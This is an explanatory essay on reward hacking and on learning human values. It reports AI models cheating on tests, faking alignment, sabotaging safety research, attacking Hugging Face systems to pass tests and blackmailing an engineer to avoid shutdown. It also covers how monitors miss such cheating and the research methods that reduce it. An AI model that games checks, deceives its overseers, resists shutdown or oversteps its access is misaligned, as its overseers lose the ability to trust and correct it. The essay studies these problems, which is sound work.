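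Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 25 scenarios in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports the highest rates, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If each opportunity were independent, an agent with a rate of 0.8 per cent would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities, and an agent with a rate of 4.1 per cent would have a 98 per cent chance.

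The spread makes it unlikely that training on checks inevitably leads to cheating. Cheating also doesn't simply increase with ability. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Rogero describes another benchmark on which more capable models cheated less overall.

A model won't necessarily learn to exploit a flaw in a check. In *Steering RL Training*, a small model that could earn its reward by interfering with the check learned to do so in every run, within about 100 steps, and ended up cheating 79 per cent of the time. But EleutherAI's models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told the models to look for flaws. A model has to cheat at least occasionally before training can reinforce cheating, so whether it learns to cheat depends partly on how easily it comes across the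 flaw.

### From cheating on code to other misbehaviour

Models that learn to cheat on coding tasks may also start to behave badly in other ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a November 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training, its behaviour became worse on all six of the researchers' other tests.

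According to a summary of *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, the model pretended to share its developers' aims in 50 per cent of responses on one test and sabotaged safety research in 12 per cent of cases on another, though nobody had trained it to do either. As with the goblins, the cheating began with a faulty reward, and what the model learned carried over to situations where that reward didn't apply.

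Instructions that strictly forbade cheating made the model's other misbehaviour worse. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced this other misbehaviour, although the model cheated just as much. One possible explanation is that a model learns to break rules when it is rewarded for cheating that was forbidden, but not when it had permission to cheat. Rogero notes that researchers still have a poor understanding of why this works, and that others have found gaps in it.

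Anthropic's researchers also tried to repair the model with human feedback. According to Rogero, this removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Testing the model only by chatting with it would have missed the remaining bad behaviour.

Because of the hints, the experiment can't show how often models discover cheating on their own, but it does show that a faulty check can lead to much worse problems than some bad code.

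### Which failures are easier to find and fix?

The percentages for ratings and checks don't show which signal leads models to learn more proxies, because Bharadwaj and colleagues chose pairs of answers that would expose a bias, and Zhong and colleagues set tasks that nobody could pass honestly. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same tasks with each signal. There is better evidence about what happens after something has gone wrong.

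Cheating on a check is easier to establish, because the model has usually broken a stated rule. Finding it still takes judgement, because someone has to read what the model did. AI monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on Zhong and colleagues' short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the large projects. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that AI judges were very effective in clear cases and that extra tests hidden from the agent added little. NIST, the US standards agency, has people confirm each case its software finds and warns that other cases may go undetected. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its counts as lower bounds for the same reason.

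There is often no explicit rule to check human ratings against. When the GPT-4o update did well in its trial, the only evidence against it at that point was a few testers' unease. Controlled pairs can show that a reward model's scores differ from people's judgments, but not that those judgments are right, because the standard is another set of ratings.

Repairs also work differently for automatic checks and reward models. Hiding the tests from an agent reduces successful cheating almost to zero, but Zhong and colleagues found that it also reduced honest performance. Letting the agent read the tests but not change them restored performance but left other ways to cheat. Programmers cannot block a reward model's bias at a single point. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward model on examples that counted against each bias. This cut its average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5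 per cent but slightly increased disagreement for lists and flattery.

When developers make a check stricter, models often cheat in other ways or on other tasks. Rogero describes agents that looked for another route when developers blocked the first, and models that stopped cheating on standard tasks but started again on harder ones. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

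A stricter check still covers only what a program can verify. When software verifies every step of a formal proof, passing the check is almost the same as doing the task, as long as the theorem is stated correctly. Most programming tasks have no check that complete. Tests can show that a program gives the right output in the cases they cover, but a person or another model still has to rate whether the code is easy to maintain or does what the customer had in mind.

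## Do language models that understand human values remove the difficulty?

A language model can often make a good guess about whether a program does what a customer had in mind, which tests can't settle. Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this ability should make people more hopeful about specifying human values. He wrote in October, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and addressed Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, three people associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). All three replied, and much of the dispute was about what they had claimed earlier.

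### Understanding, judging and caring

Barnett's argument depends on distinguishing three achievements. A machine understands human values if it knows enough to predict what people would approve of. This knowledge may be useless to people, because the machine could lie or stay silent. People have a usable value function if they can describe any outcome to it and get a reliable rating of how good that outcome is. A machine cares about human values if it acts to bring about outcomes that are good by that standard.

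According to Barnett, MIRI's writers always expected that an advanced machine would understand human values and that making it care about them would be hard. But he said they also expected a usable value function to be hard to get, mainly because of the complexity of value, and he thought GPT-4 had gone a long way towards supplying one. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even when that differed from what they literally said. He expected that people would soon be able to describe an outcome to a later model, ask whether it was good, and rely on the answer about as much as on a person's. The user of the Outcome Pump could then have had a model reject every future in which the mother fell or burned, without a list of patches.

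Barnett accepts that none of this makes a machine care, but he claims that it gives designers something simpler to make the machine care about. They would have to make it pursue the output of one program, which they can refer to in a line of code, rather than instil everything people value. He relied on what readers could see by talking to GPT-4 and reported no measurements of its moral judgement. He also offered to bet that models would soon tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as people do.

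Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He thinks prediction is straightforward in theory, but shaping what a machine wants is not. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. The machine might need them, but they give no reason to expect it to work.

In 2024 Yudkowsky guessed that designers have to get a few tens of thousands of bits of information into a machine's preferences. He used 13,333 bits as his example, though he said that anything from a hundred to a billion would be much the same problem. He added that his essay on wishes left open how hard it would be to get them in, and did not rule out that people might only have to type in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

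Bensinger asked what anyone gains by consulting a model when a machine could consult a person. Another participant pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask what's good" is also a very short program, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. This comparison understates the model's usefulness, because a person on the telephone is slow and lacks the context, whereas a language model can check thousands of plans and might even share the planner's understanding of the world. But the objection shows that a short way to refer to good judgement isn't enough by itself.

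A third participant made the same point with biology. Suppose researchers want a cell with 500 particular gene variants. They can specify the target by listing the variants in a file, but they still need a way to edit the cell. Developers of language models do have such a tool, training, but the two sides disagree about how well it works. Bensinger repeated the argument that reality corrects wrong beliefs but not wrong goals. A critic answered that training corrects whatever the designers choose to score. If half of the training cases test behaviour, training penalises bad behaviour just as it penalises bad predictions.

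Bensinger had two replies. A machine that knows what its trainers want, but wants something else, can earn the same rewards as one that shares their goal. And learning half of a goal creates no pressure to learn the rest. The critic disputed the second reply, arguing that trainers correct finer mistakes once the coarse ones are gone. A model that has learned never to lie, for example, can then learn that lying to Nazis is acceptable. This seems right as long as the trainers can see and judge the mistakes. It doesn't answer the first reply, since a machine that behaves well for the wrong reason makes no mistakes for the trainers to correct. Højmark and colleagues ran experiments on o3 to try to detect good behavior of this kind.

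### What did the earlier texts claim?

Several of the older texts support Barnett's claim that MIRI's writers thought values hard to specify. Arbital says a nice AI is difficult to build because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". In December 2015 Yudkowsky defined the *Value identification problem* as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent", and he named complexity of value as a central difficulty. Bensinger objected that this very short page doesn't make clear whether the pinpointing has to happen in the agent's beliefs or in its goals. A fuller copy, Arbital's *Value identification problem*, suggests it has to happen in the goals, since one of the sub-problems it lists is how a machine that sees healthy patients only as pixels on a webcam could get to the right "goal concept".

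Barnett's best quotation comes from *Updated deference*, a page about whether a machine that is unsure of its own goal would let people shut it down. The writer, whom Barnett takes to be Yudkowsky, wishes for a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value, and thinks this "probably solves the whole problem". So a value function did once seem important, but the one described there would do much more than GPT-4 does. It would return what people truly value rather than an average person's opinion, and it would work from a description of the physical world, whereas GPT-4 works from text.

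The distinction between understanding human values and caring about them is much older than GPT-4. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky used Hume's law, that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone, to argue that intelligence by itself would not prevent a bad outcome. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* supports part of each side. It warns that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them. It also says that it is implausible, even for simple tasks, that anyone could write out the operators' full intentions for a machine, and that a training set covering everything people value would be hard to create for the same reason.

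Soares's paper on value learning has had two abstracts, and each side can cite one in its favor. The version in MIRI's *New report* (2015) warns that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor", which is close to Barnett's reading. In his reply to Barnett, Soares quoted a different version, which warns that even a machine able to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them.

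Barnett also cites a sentence from this paper that says it would be "no easy task" to extract preferences safely from a model of a human, which he takes to be about learning values from human data. Bensinger has the better reading. He points out that the surrounding paragraph is about finding the part of a machine's world model that represents a person's preferences, and keeping track of it as the model changes. He also recalled that in 2014 MIRI chose the term "value specification" for the part of the alignment problem that would remain once someone could make a machine reliably maximise diamonds. MIRI considered that part fairly small but not trivial.

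The arguments in the replies therefore predate GPT-4, but Barnett is right that MIRI's writers expected a usable specification of values to take serious work. Bensinger also conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, before it matched people in science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny would be only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English.

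As one person replied to Yudkowsky, machines have come to understand human values before reaching lethal levels of capability, so people can use that understanding while they can still retrain the system. If it had come only when machines were too powerful to correct, it would have been too late to help designers. This timing is a good reason to be more hopeful than a reader of the older texts would have been, even if getting machines to care about human values remains harder than getting them to understand those values.

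### Everyday judgement and full reflection

The two sides also mean different things by "human values". Barnett mostly means the judgements people give when asked. Yudkowsky and Soares often mean something closer to coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. GPT-4 could plausibly supply everyday judgements, as most people can. Working out what people would want on reflection would require new moral ideas and arguments, and producing those may be as hard as original science.

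Soares said the hard part is singling out concepts that stay good when a powerful system optimises for them, which ordinary people can't do directly either. He contrasted this with getting a machine to call an ambulance for a woman in labour whose driver has a flat tyre, which he said nobody at MIRI had thought was the hard part. Barnett asked for a task that people could do and models would still fail at by 2028. Soares reluctantly suggested inventing something like extrapolated volition when asked what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the next generation of models to manage this if they were trained only on text from before 1990. He called this only a tangential test, because he thinks such schemes contain little of what is worth wanting.

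Barnett thinks the higher standard is unreasonable. In his essay on wishes, Yudkowsky refers to the judgements "you would make", which an ordinary brain contains, and he has said elsewhere that he would settle for a machine that doesn't kill everyone. Arbital also advised starting with machines that do limited tasks, such as curing cancer without harming patients, and suggested that describing a safe way to do one task might be much easier than describing everything people value. Barnett's standard seems about right for tasks like these, since both a sensible person and a language model know that nobody should kidnap patients for a trial.

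Matching human opinion on everyday dilemmas is too low a standard for a machine that decides what the far future should contain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* notes that people with very different worldviews agree today on the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but that these goods are useful for almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want a hospital, but they may want very different things once a machine can build whatever they ask for. A model could therefore match human opinion on thousands of everyday dilemmas without showing which of these views it would apply to cases nobody has faced.

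### Would many kinds of mind share our concepts?

Wentworth, who described the pointers problem, also proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, according to which many kinds of mind will form the same concepts because of how the world is structured. A litre of gas contains far more molecules than anyone could track, but collisions soon scramble the details. A few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, then summarise nearly everything about the gas that affects things far away. Natural concepts are summaries of this kind. Someone who knows that an object is a tree can predict a lot about it without knowing the position of each leaf, so any learner with limited memory has a reason to form the concept.

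If this is true of the things people care about, values would be easier to specify. A machine would have the concept of a person before anyone tried to teach it, and a few examples might be enough to identify that concept, because the strange alternatives would be hard for the machine to represent. The concept would also probably survive when the machine replaced its model of the world, unlike the diamond maker's concept of carbon. Soares, trying to restate Barnett's argument, suggested that the success of language models might mean value is more like diamond and less like random noise.

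However, language models are weak evidence for the hypothesis, because they learn from text that people wrote. They would pick up human concepts even if no other kind of mind formed them. For example, a model can explain the rules of cricket, which people invented.

Kindness may be an exception in another way. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that our ancestors could have gained the benefits of kindness in many other ways. For instance, a creature could get most of the benefits of cooperation by keeping strict accounts of favours and fearing revenge. Which solution a species ends up with would depend on accidents of its history, and a machine has a different history. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about children in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*. He says the right upbringing usually makes them kind because humans are born with a particular set of parts from which kindness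 is easy to build, and the same upbringing would not work on every possible mind.

These arguments concern where the motive comes from. A machine could have an excellent concept of kindness, because predicting people requires one, without being any kinder. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, kindness would be easier to refer to, but a designer would still have to get the machine to act on it.

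Making goals easier to refer to may not favour the intended one. If a system has about a million concepts, it takes only 20 bits to pick one out, since 2²⁰ is about a million. That is far fewer than Yudkowsky's 13,333, but "what the raters approve of" is one of the million too. One participant in the exchange argued that a better model of the world shortens the description of every goal, while a learner's inductive bias depends on the differences in length between them. Suppose the intended goal takes 22 bits and pleasing the raters takes 20. A learner that halves a goal's odds for each extra bit would favour pleasing the raters by 4 to 1, and the odds would be the same if the two goals took 13,335 and 13,333 bits.

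### Using a language model as the value function

Suppose designers took up Barnett's proposal and had a planning system submit each plan to a language model for approval. The language model would be judging a description, so its verdict could be no more reliable than that description. If a thief replaced the diamond with a picture and the planner still reported "the diamond is in the vault", even a language model with perfect values would approve. Designers would still have to make sure the descriptions matched the world, as they would for a goal about diamonds.

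Even with honest descriptions, the number of plans the system considers makes a difference. Suppose the judge approves every good plan and wrongly approves only one bad plan in a thousand, and the planner tries a million plans at random:

| Task | Good plans, all approved | Bad plans approved | Chance that an approved plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| Hard | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
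| Very hard | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but its approvals become unreliable on the very hard task because good plans are so rare that the bad plans it approves by mistake outnumber them. A second judge whose mistakes were independent would reduce the 1,000 bad approvals to about one. But language models learn from much the same text, so a second model may well approve the same bad plans. People would have this problem too, because an average person's judgement is good enough for choosing among the plans people usually propose, but would let through many bad plans in a search of a million.

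A planner trained to win approval would do worse than one that guesses at random, because it would learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Some of these mistakes are easy to find. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, measured a bias toward flattery in language models acting as judges. Training a planner hard to win such a judge's approval could make its plans worse, just as similar training made answers worse in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Neither study tested moral verdicts, but nothing about a moral question makes a judge less biased toward flattery.

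Yudkowsky objected more generally that a value function can't be attached to a machine directly. It has to exist physically, for example as a person with a button or a program on a server, so a machine could seize control of it, as with the button in the strawberry task. Barnett replied that checking a plan is usually easier than producing one, and that people could use simpler tools, with no goals of their own, to help monitor the machine. He expects these people and tools to stay in control nearly all the time. That forecast about oversight can't be inferred from how well a model answers ethical questions.

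Barnett's proposal therefore works best as a check on a system that isn't trying to get around it. A model that reviews an assistant's ordinary plans and refers doubtful ones to a person would catch most of the blunders described in the essay on wishes. But if a powerful system were trained to maximise favourable verdicts from the same model, those verdicts would be a proxy like any other.

### What does a name add to examples?

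More photographs of smiling people would not have taught Yudkowsky's imagined machine to exclude other things shaped like smiles. A yes-or-no label gives at most one bit of information about which concept is intended, and none if the rival concepts agree on the example. A designer can now tell a language model to count smiling people and leave out pictures of smiles, and it will classify a molecular smiley face correctly without having seen one. The model has already learned both concepts from many sentences in which people used them differently, so the instruction only has to select one.

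Language also lets a system ask about what the examples left out. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* gives the example of a training set that labels happy people "good" and suffering people "bad", and a machine that concludes it should build simple animatronic figures that look happy. To prevent this, the system would have to identify the questions its training set doesn't settle and put the important ones to its operators. For example, it should ask whether the human-shaped things have to be human, but it needn't ask whether a breeze matters. The agenda listed this as an open technical problem. Current language models can draw up such questions in seconds and can usually pick out the ones people would care about.

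A name is no more precise than people's use of it. The word "person" did not settle whether to remove Terri Schiavo's feeding tube, and "comfortable" does not specify which guest's preference a hotel's heating system should follow. A name also helps only if the system acts on it. Zhong and colleagues' stricter instructions were clear, but GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the tasks from large software projects.

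## Which changes to the training signal help a system learn the intended concept?

Naming the intended concept doesn't guarantee that a system will act on it, so designers also try to teach it through training. They can change the training examples, the reward model, the way people give ratings, or what the examples teach besides the right answer. Several of these changes have worked in experiments, but each requires the designers to know or supply something.

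### Adding examples that rule out the proxy

The most direct remedy is to add examples in which the proxy and the intended concept give different answers. Moving the coin in 2 per cent of the CoinRun levels greatly improved the agent, and in the example with two features a single conflicting case made the rule ignore the proxy. More data of the original kind does not have this effect. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, 2020) makes the same point about images and text. It reports that networks did better on data unlike their training set after learning from pairs of examples that differ as little as possible but have different labels. One pair might be a favourable film review with the word "gripping" and a copy with "dull" in its place. The two reviews have the same length, subject and style, so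 none of these can explain why their labels differ.

Someone has to write or find these pairs, which usually requires knowing what the proxy is. All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) need labels that mark where the proxy is present. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, finds the exceptions to the proxy without such labels. A trained network classifies the examples that fit the proxy with one shared rule, but it has to fit the exceptions one by one, so a small, fixed change to the input flips its answers on the exceptions far more often. Kumar then rebalances the training data using the examples this test identifies.

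In the standard bird photographs, where most waterbirds appear in front of water, this method raised accuracy on the hardest group of pictures from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent. With labels marking the true groups, accuracy reached 85.8 per cent. The method can find only exceptions that are in the training data. A network would presumably also fit a rater's occasional mistakes one by one, and the method would then give those extra weight.

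### Training rules that disagree

A training set may contain no examples that separate the intended concept from a proxy. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of photographs that always show cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could label all of them correctly using either the animal or the background. The paper's method, DivDis, learns both rules, and a person then chooses the intended one.

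DivDis trains a network with a shared part that extracts features and two or more "heads" that each make their own prediction. Every head has to fit the training labels, and the heads also make predictions on unlabelled photographs from the setting where designers will use the system, which might include cows on sand. Training penalises the heads if one head's predictions on these photographs give information about another's. Rewarding opposite answers would work less well, because a second head could use the same feature as the first and reverse its answers on the new photographs. DivDis then picks the photographs on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and the head with the most correct answers is selected.

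Lee and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs after removing every exception from the training set. DivDis reached 82.4 per cent accuracy on its worst group, compared with 34.8 per cent for a pair of networks trained without the penalty. With labels for four pictures from the new setting, DivDis did better than two standard methods with 128.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the same idea to the agent that ran past the coin. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward there. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person can choose between them by looking at one typical high-scoring picture for each. The agent then trained further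 on the chosen function, and the researchers tested it on 50,000 new levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after the human choice | 71.7% |

An agent can collect many coins by accident just by moving right, so the ordinary agent's score is weak evidence of its goal. The last agent turned back for coins that the ordinary agent had passed. It still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels, though monsters and lava, rather than the wrong goal, may have caused some of those misses.

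These methods are sensitive to the choice of unlabelled examples. DivDis pushes its heads towards independence, and two independent yes-or-no rules that each answer "yes" half the time will disagree on about half of all cases. Suppose the target and the proxy differ on only 10 of 100 unlabelled pictures. Independent heads would disagree on about 50, including about 40 where the target and the proxy agree, and one head is wrong on each of those 40. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured losses of up to 30 percentage points as the share of unlabelled examples on which the target and the proxy differ moved away from the level that suited each method. If the two never differ in the unlabelled data, these methods can do no better than chance. Training more than two rules brought no meaningful improvement.

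*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of ACE that needs only a lower bound on how often the rules differ. With a bound of 10 per cent, the heads in this example would have to disagree only on the 10 pictures where they already disagree most. The method did poorly when the bound was higher than the true rate, so someone has to estimate that rate.

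Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on the "Diamond in a Vault" benchmark, named after the guarded-diamond thought experiment. A network learns from trusted cases, in which the measurements are accurate, and then has to distinguish real successes from cases in which an agent has tampered with the measurements. ACE did this almost as well as the best existing method. Agents in this benchmark tamper only when the outcome is bad, so the intended rule is the one that outputs "no" when the two rules disagree, and nobody had to choose between them. Daniels and colleagues warn that disagreement alone won't always reveal the intended concept, since the heads may differ over some unrelated feature.

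All these methods need examples, labelled or not, in which the target and the proxy differ. Some are easy to collect, such as photographs of ducks on grass. But the case that mattered for Yudkowsky's happiness detector was a molecular smiley face, which no machine has made yet, so somebody has to imagine it before a learner can train on it. Language models can suggest many such cases, but a more capable system can also bring about more situations that neither the models nor their users have thought of. The person who chooses between the rules also has to judge correctly. If User2 can't tell that a strawberry is plastic, her answer will favour the rule about her own beliefs.

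### Correcting the reward model

Reward models for chatbots learn proxies such as jargon from people's comparisons of answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model designed to keep such features out of the score. The model splits its internal summary of an answer into two parts and uses only the first to compute the score. A separate predictor learns to guess people's preferences from the second part, while training adjusts the split to make those guesses fail. A penalty also limits how much information the first part can hold, so that it keeps only what is needed for the score.

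To test the method, the researchers planted a proxy by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80 per cent of the preferred answers in the training comparisons and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. A rule based only on this phrase, guessing when both answers or neither had it, would be right about 80 per cent of the time. A standard reward model was right only 71 per cent of the time on ordinary test pairs from the same source, so the phrase was an effective shortcut. The researchers then tested the models on pairs in which the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. The standard model was 11.4 percentage points less accurate than when trained on clean data, and the new model was 1.7 points less accurate.

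The gains were smaller without a planted phrase. On mathematics problems from other sources, the new model ranked 85.6 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 83.0 per cent for the standard one. On MATH, a set of harder problems, it did slightly worse, at 58.4 per cent against 60.2.

This method has no independent check on which features make an answer good. The first part of the summary is trained to predict people's choices. If flattery reliably wins approval, it predicts those choices, so it may well end up in the part that sets the score. The limit on information could remove a stock phrase, as it may have done in the experiment, without removing a bias that runs through the ratings.

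A designer who knows that a feature is irrelevant can state this in the training data. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, take a preferred answer, change only the irrelevant feature, and tell the learner that the two versions are equally good. If m is the gap between the scores the learner gives them, each such tie adds the loss

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

where σ turns a gap into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The loss has its minimum of 0.69 when the scores are equal and rises to 1.13 at a gap of two points, so training pushes the learner to ignore the feature. A tie has no effect if the learner already scores both versions equally. Moya and colleagues therefore choose the ties with the largest gaps.

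In one experiment, a small language model recommended one of two hotels. A hotel's quality depended on its price, distance, star rating and a fixed random amount. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, were correlated with quality in training but did not affect it. The researchers made ties by replacing those seven details, then tested the model on hotels with the correlation reversed. The model picked the better hotel 92.1 per cent of the time with 500 well-chosen ties, and 74.6 per cent with 500 chosen at random. In a similar experiment, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis in an answer, the figures were 68.4 and 59.3 per cent. These comparisons measure the benefit of choosing ties well, not the benefit of using ties at all.

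The method needs a change known to leave quality the same. Deleting emojis from an answer probably qualifies. Deleting praise is less certain to qualify, because some praise is accurate and useful.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

A designer who can't name the proxy may still know roughly how closely the reward tracks the target. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use this knowledge to train an agent against the worst true reward that is consistent with it. They start from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving that serves as the baseline, and assume that the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of r under that policy. They prove that a new policy then improves on the reference policy's true reward by at least

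r·P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

where P is how much the new policy raises the average proxy reward, and χ² (the chi-squared divergence) measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. The formula measures both rewards in standard deviations. Training looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed improvement.

Suppose r is 0.8. A cautious policy that raises the proxy by 1, with χ² at 2, has a guaranteed improvement of 0.8 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.2. A bolder policy that raises the proxy by 2, with χ² at 13, has a guarantee of 1.6 − 0.6 × 3, or −0.2, so it might be worse than the baseline. This method chooses the cautious policy, whereas ordinary training would choose the bolder one.

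The correlation gives no information about situations that the reference policy never reaches. The reward there could be arbitrarily low, so the agent should avoid them altogether. In the earlier example, a score tracked true value almost perfectly until a powerful search found a worthless state with Z at 20. This method would rule out that state because ordinary behaviour would never have reached it.

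Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated traffic, a simulated pandemic, blood sugar control, a small gridworld about watering tomatoes, and language model training. They report better worst-case rewards than an earlier method with a similar penalty, and competitive true rewards. However, they excluded runs in which a policy reached situations the reference policy had not covered, which are the cases where the guarantee doesn't hold. They also had no principled way to choose r, so they tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9.

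The drawback of this kind of protection grows as systems become more capable. People want a highly capable system partly to do things that nobody has done before, such as finding a new treatment for a disease. A guarantee based on familiar behaviour can't cover these, so an agent that acts only with such a guarantee won't attempt them.

### Helping the raters and restraining the learner

Even a well-designed reward model learns the mistakes in people's ratings. Skade's *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people rate answers more accurately, for instance by checking the facts in a reply. With fewer rating mistakes, a strategy of predicting the rater has less advantage over answering honestly. In the earlier calculation, raters misjudged 2 per cent of the honest answers, which allowed this strategy to grow from 1 per cent of a model's answers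 to half in about 230 rounds of training. If AI assistance cut the error rate to 0.1 per cent, the same growth would take about 4,600 rounds.

A delay of this size could be very useful, but the strategy still wins eventually if any predictable mistakes remain. Skade thinks scalable oversight probably won't be enough by itself, since a system trained to predict reward may learn to value the reward or something close to it. As the system grows more capable, it may also predict its raters in enough detail to find mistakes that their assistants miss, so the assistants have to improve at least as fast as the system they are checking.

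Arbital proposes conservatism, in which a machine reaches its goal in ways as similar as possible to the ones people approved in training. In the strawberry and pedestal task, if User1 always bought the fruit at one supermarket, a conservative machine would go to the same supermarket and buy the same brand. It would have no reason to build a plastic strawberry or a robot that presses the button. This restriction has much the same drawback as Liu and colleagues' penalty, because it also discourages useful new methods. It also needs a measure of similarity, and choosing one brings back the original problem, since a measure that compares photographs would rate a plastic strawberry as very similar to a real one.

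A machine can also ask people which concept they meant. DivDis and the CoinRun agent do this in a simple form, and it works because neither can influence the answer. A machine that can act in the world could fool the person it consults, so it would have to describe hypothetical cases instead of creating real ones. The description has to include the details that distinguish the possible meanings. For example, a picture of the factory that made a plastic strawberry would help User2, while pictures of the strawberry from every side would not.

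Some proposals involve keeping a system from learning about its raters at all. Skade mentions keeping it from finding out about reward, how people train AI and, if possible, the people who rate it. This would be difficult with a chatbot, which has to predict how people will respond and learns from a vast amount of public text. It also gets harder as systems become more capable, because a better reasoner can infer more from the same hints.

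Skade also suggests instilling good values early and stopping training before the system comes to value reward itself. In the calculation with a 2 per cent rate of mistakes, stopping after 100 rounds would leave the rater-predicting strategy at about 7 per cent of answers. Early stopping protects less when the system already understands its raters well. Such a system might start by using that strategy in 10 per cent of its answers, and the same 100 rounds would raise that to about 46 per cent.

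Arbital suggests testing safeguards in a small artificial world, because a forbidden rule may return in another form once the machine is more capable. The simulated rater would make regular mistakes, and the learner would later discover new facts about the rater or new ways to press the button. A safeguard that failed there would be unlikely to work on a more capable machine.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

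Designers can also give a system the reasons behind the behaviour they want. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing this in older Claude models.

The researchers first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option. They then produced new transcripts in which the model also discussed its ethics and values. In another set, the user, not the model, faced a difficult ethical choice, and the model gave advice. The table shows the average rate of harmful actions across three tests and the amount of training text in tokens, the word fragments that language models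 process.

| Extra training | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good actions and reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on good actions alone helped surprisingly little, even though the training cases closely resembled the test, possibly because refusing to blackmail an engineer is consistent with many rules, including "refuse when the story looks like this one". A stated reason can exclude many of those rules at once, whereas a disambiguating example excludes only the rules that give the wrong answer in that case.

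The quality of the reasons mattered a lot. Claude produced the advice by drafting a reply and then rewriting it to follow the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19 per cent. They also tried selecting good transcripts with the preference model from Claude's ordinary training, which worked even worse than the first method. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, was a poor judge of proper behaviour in these situations.

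Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while training on the advice produced the best overall result on an older version of those audits. This difference matters more than the scores on the original test, because a model trained on cases like a test can pass it and still behave badly elsewhere, and the test then fails to detect the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

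Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

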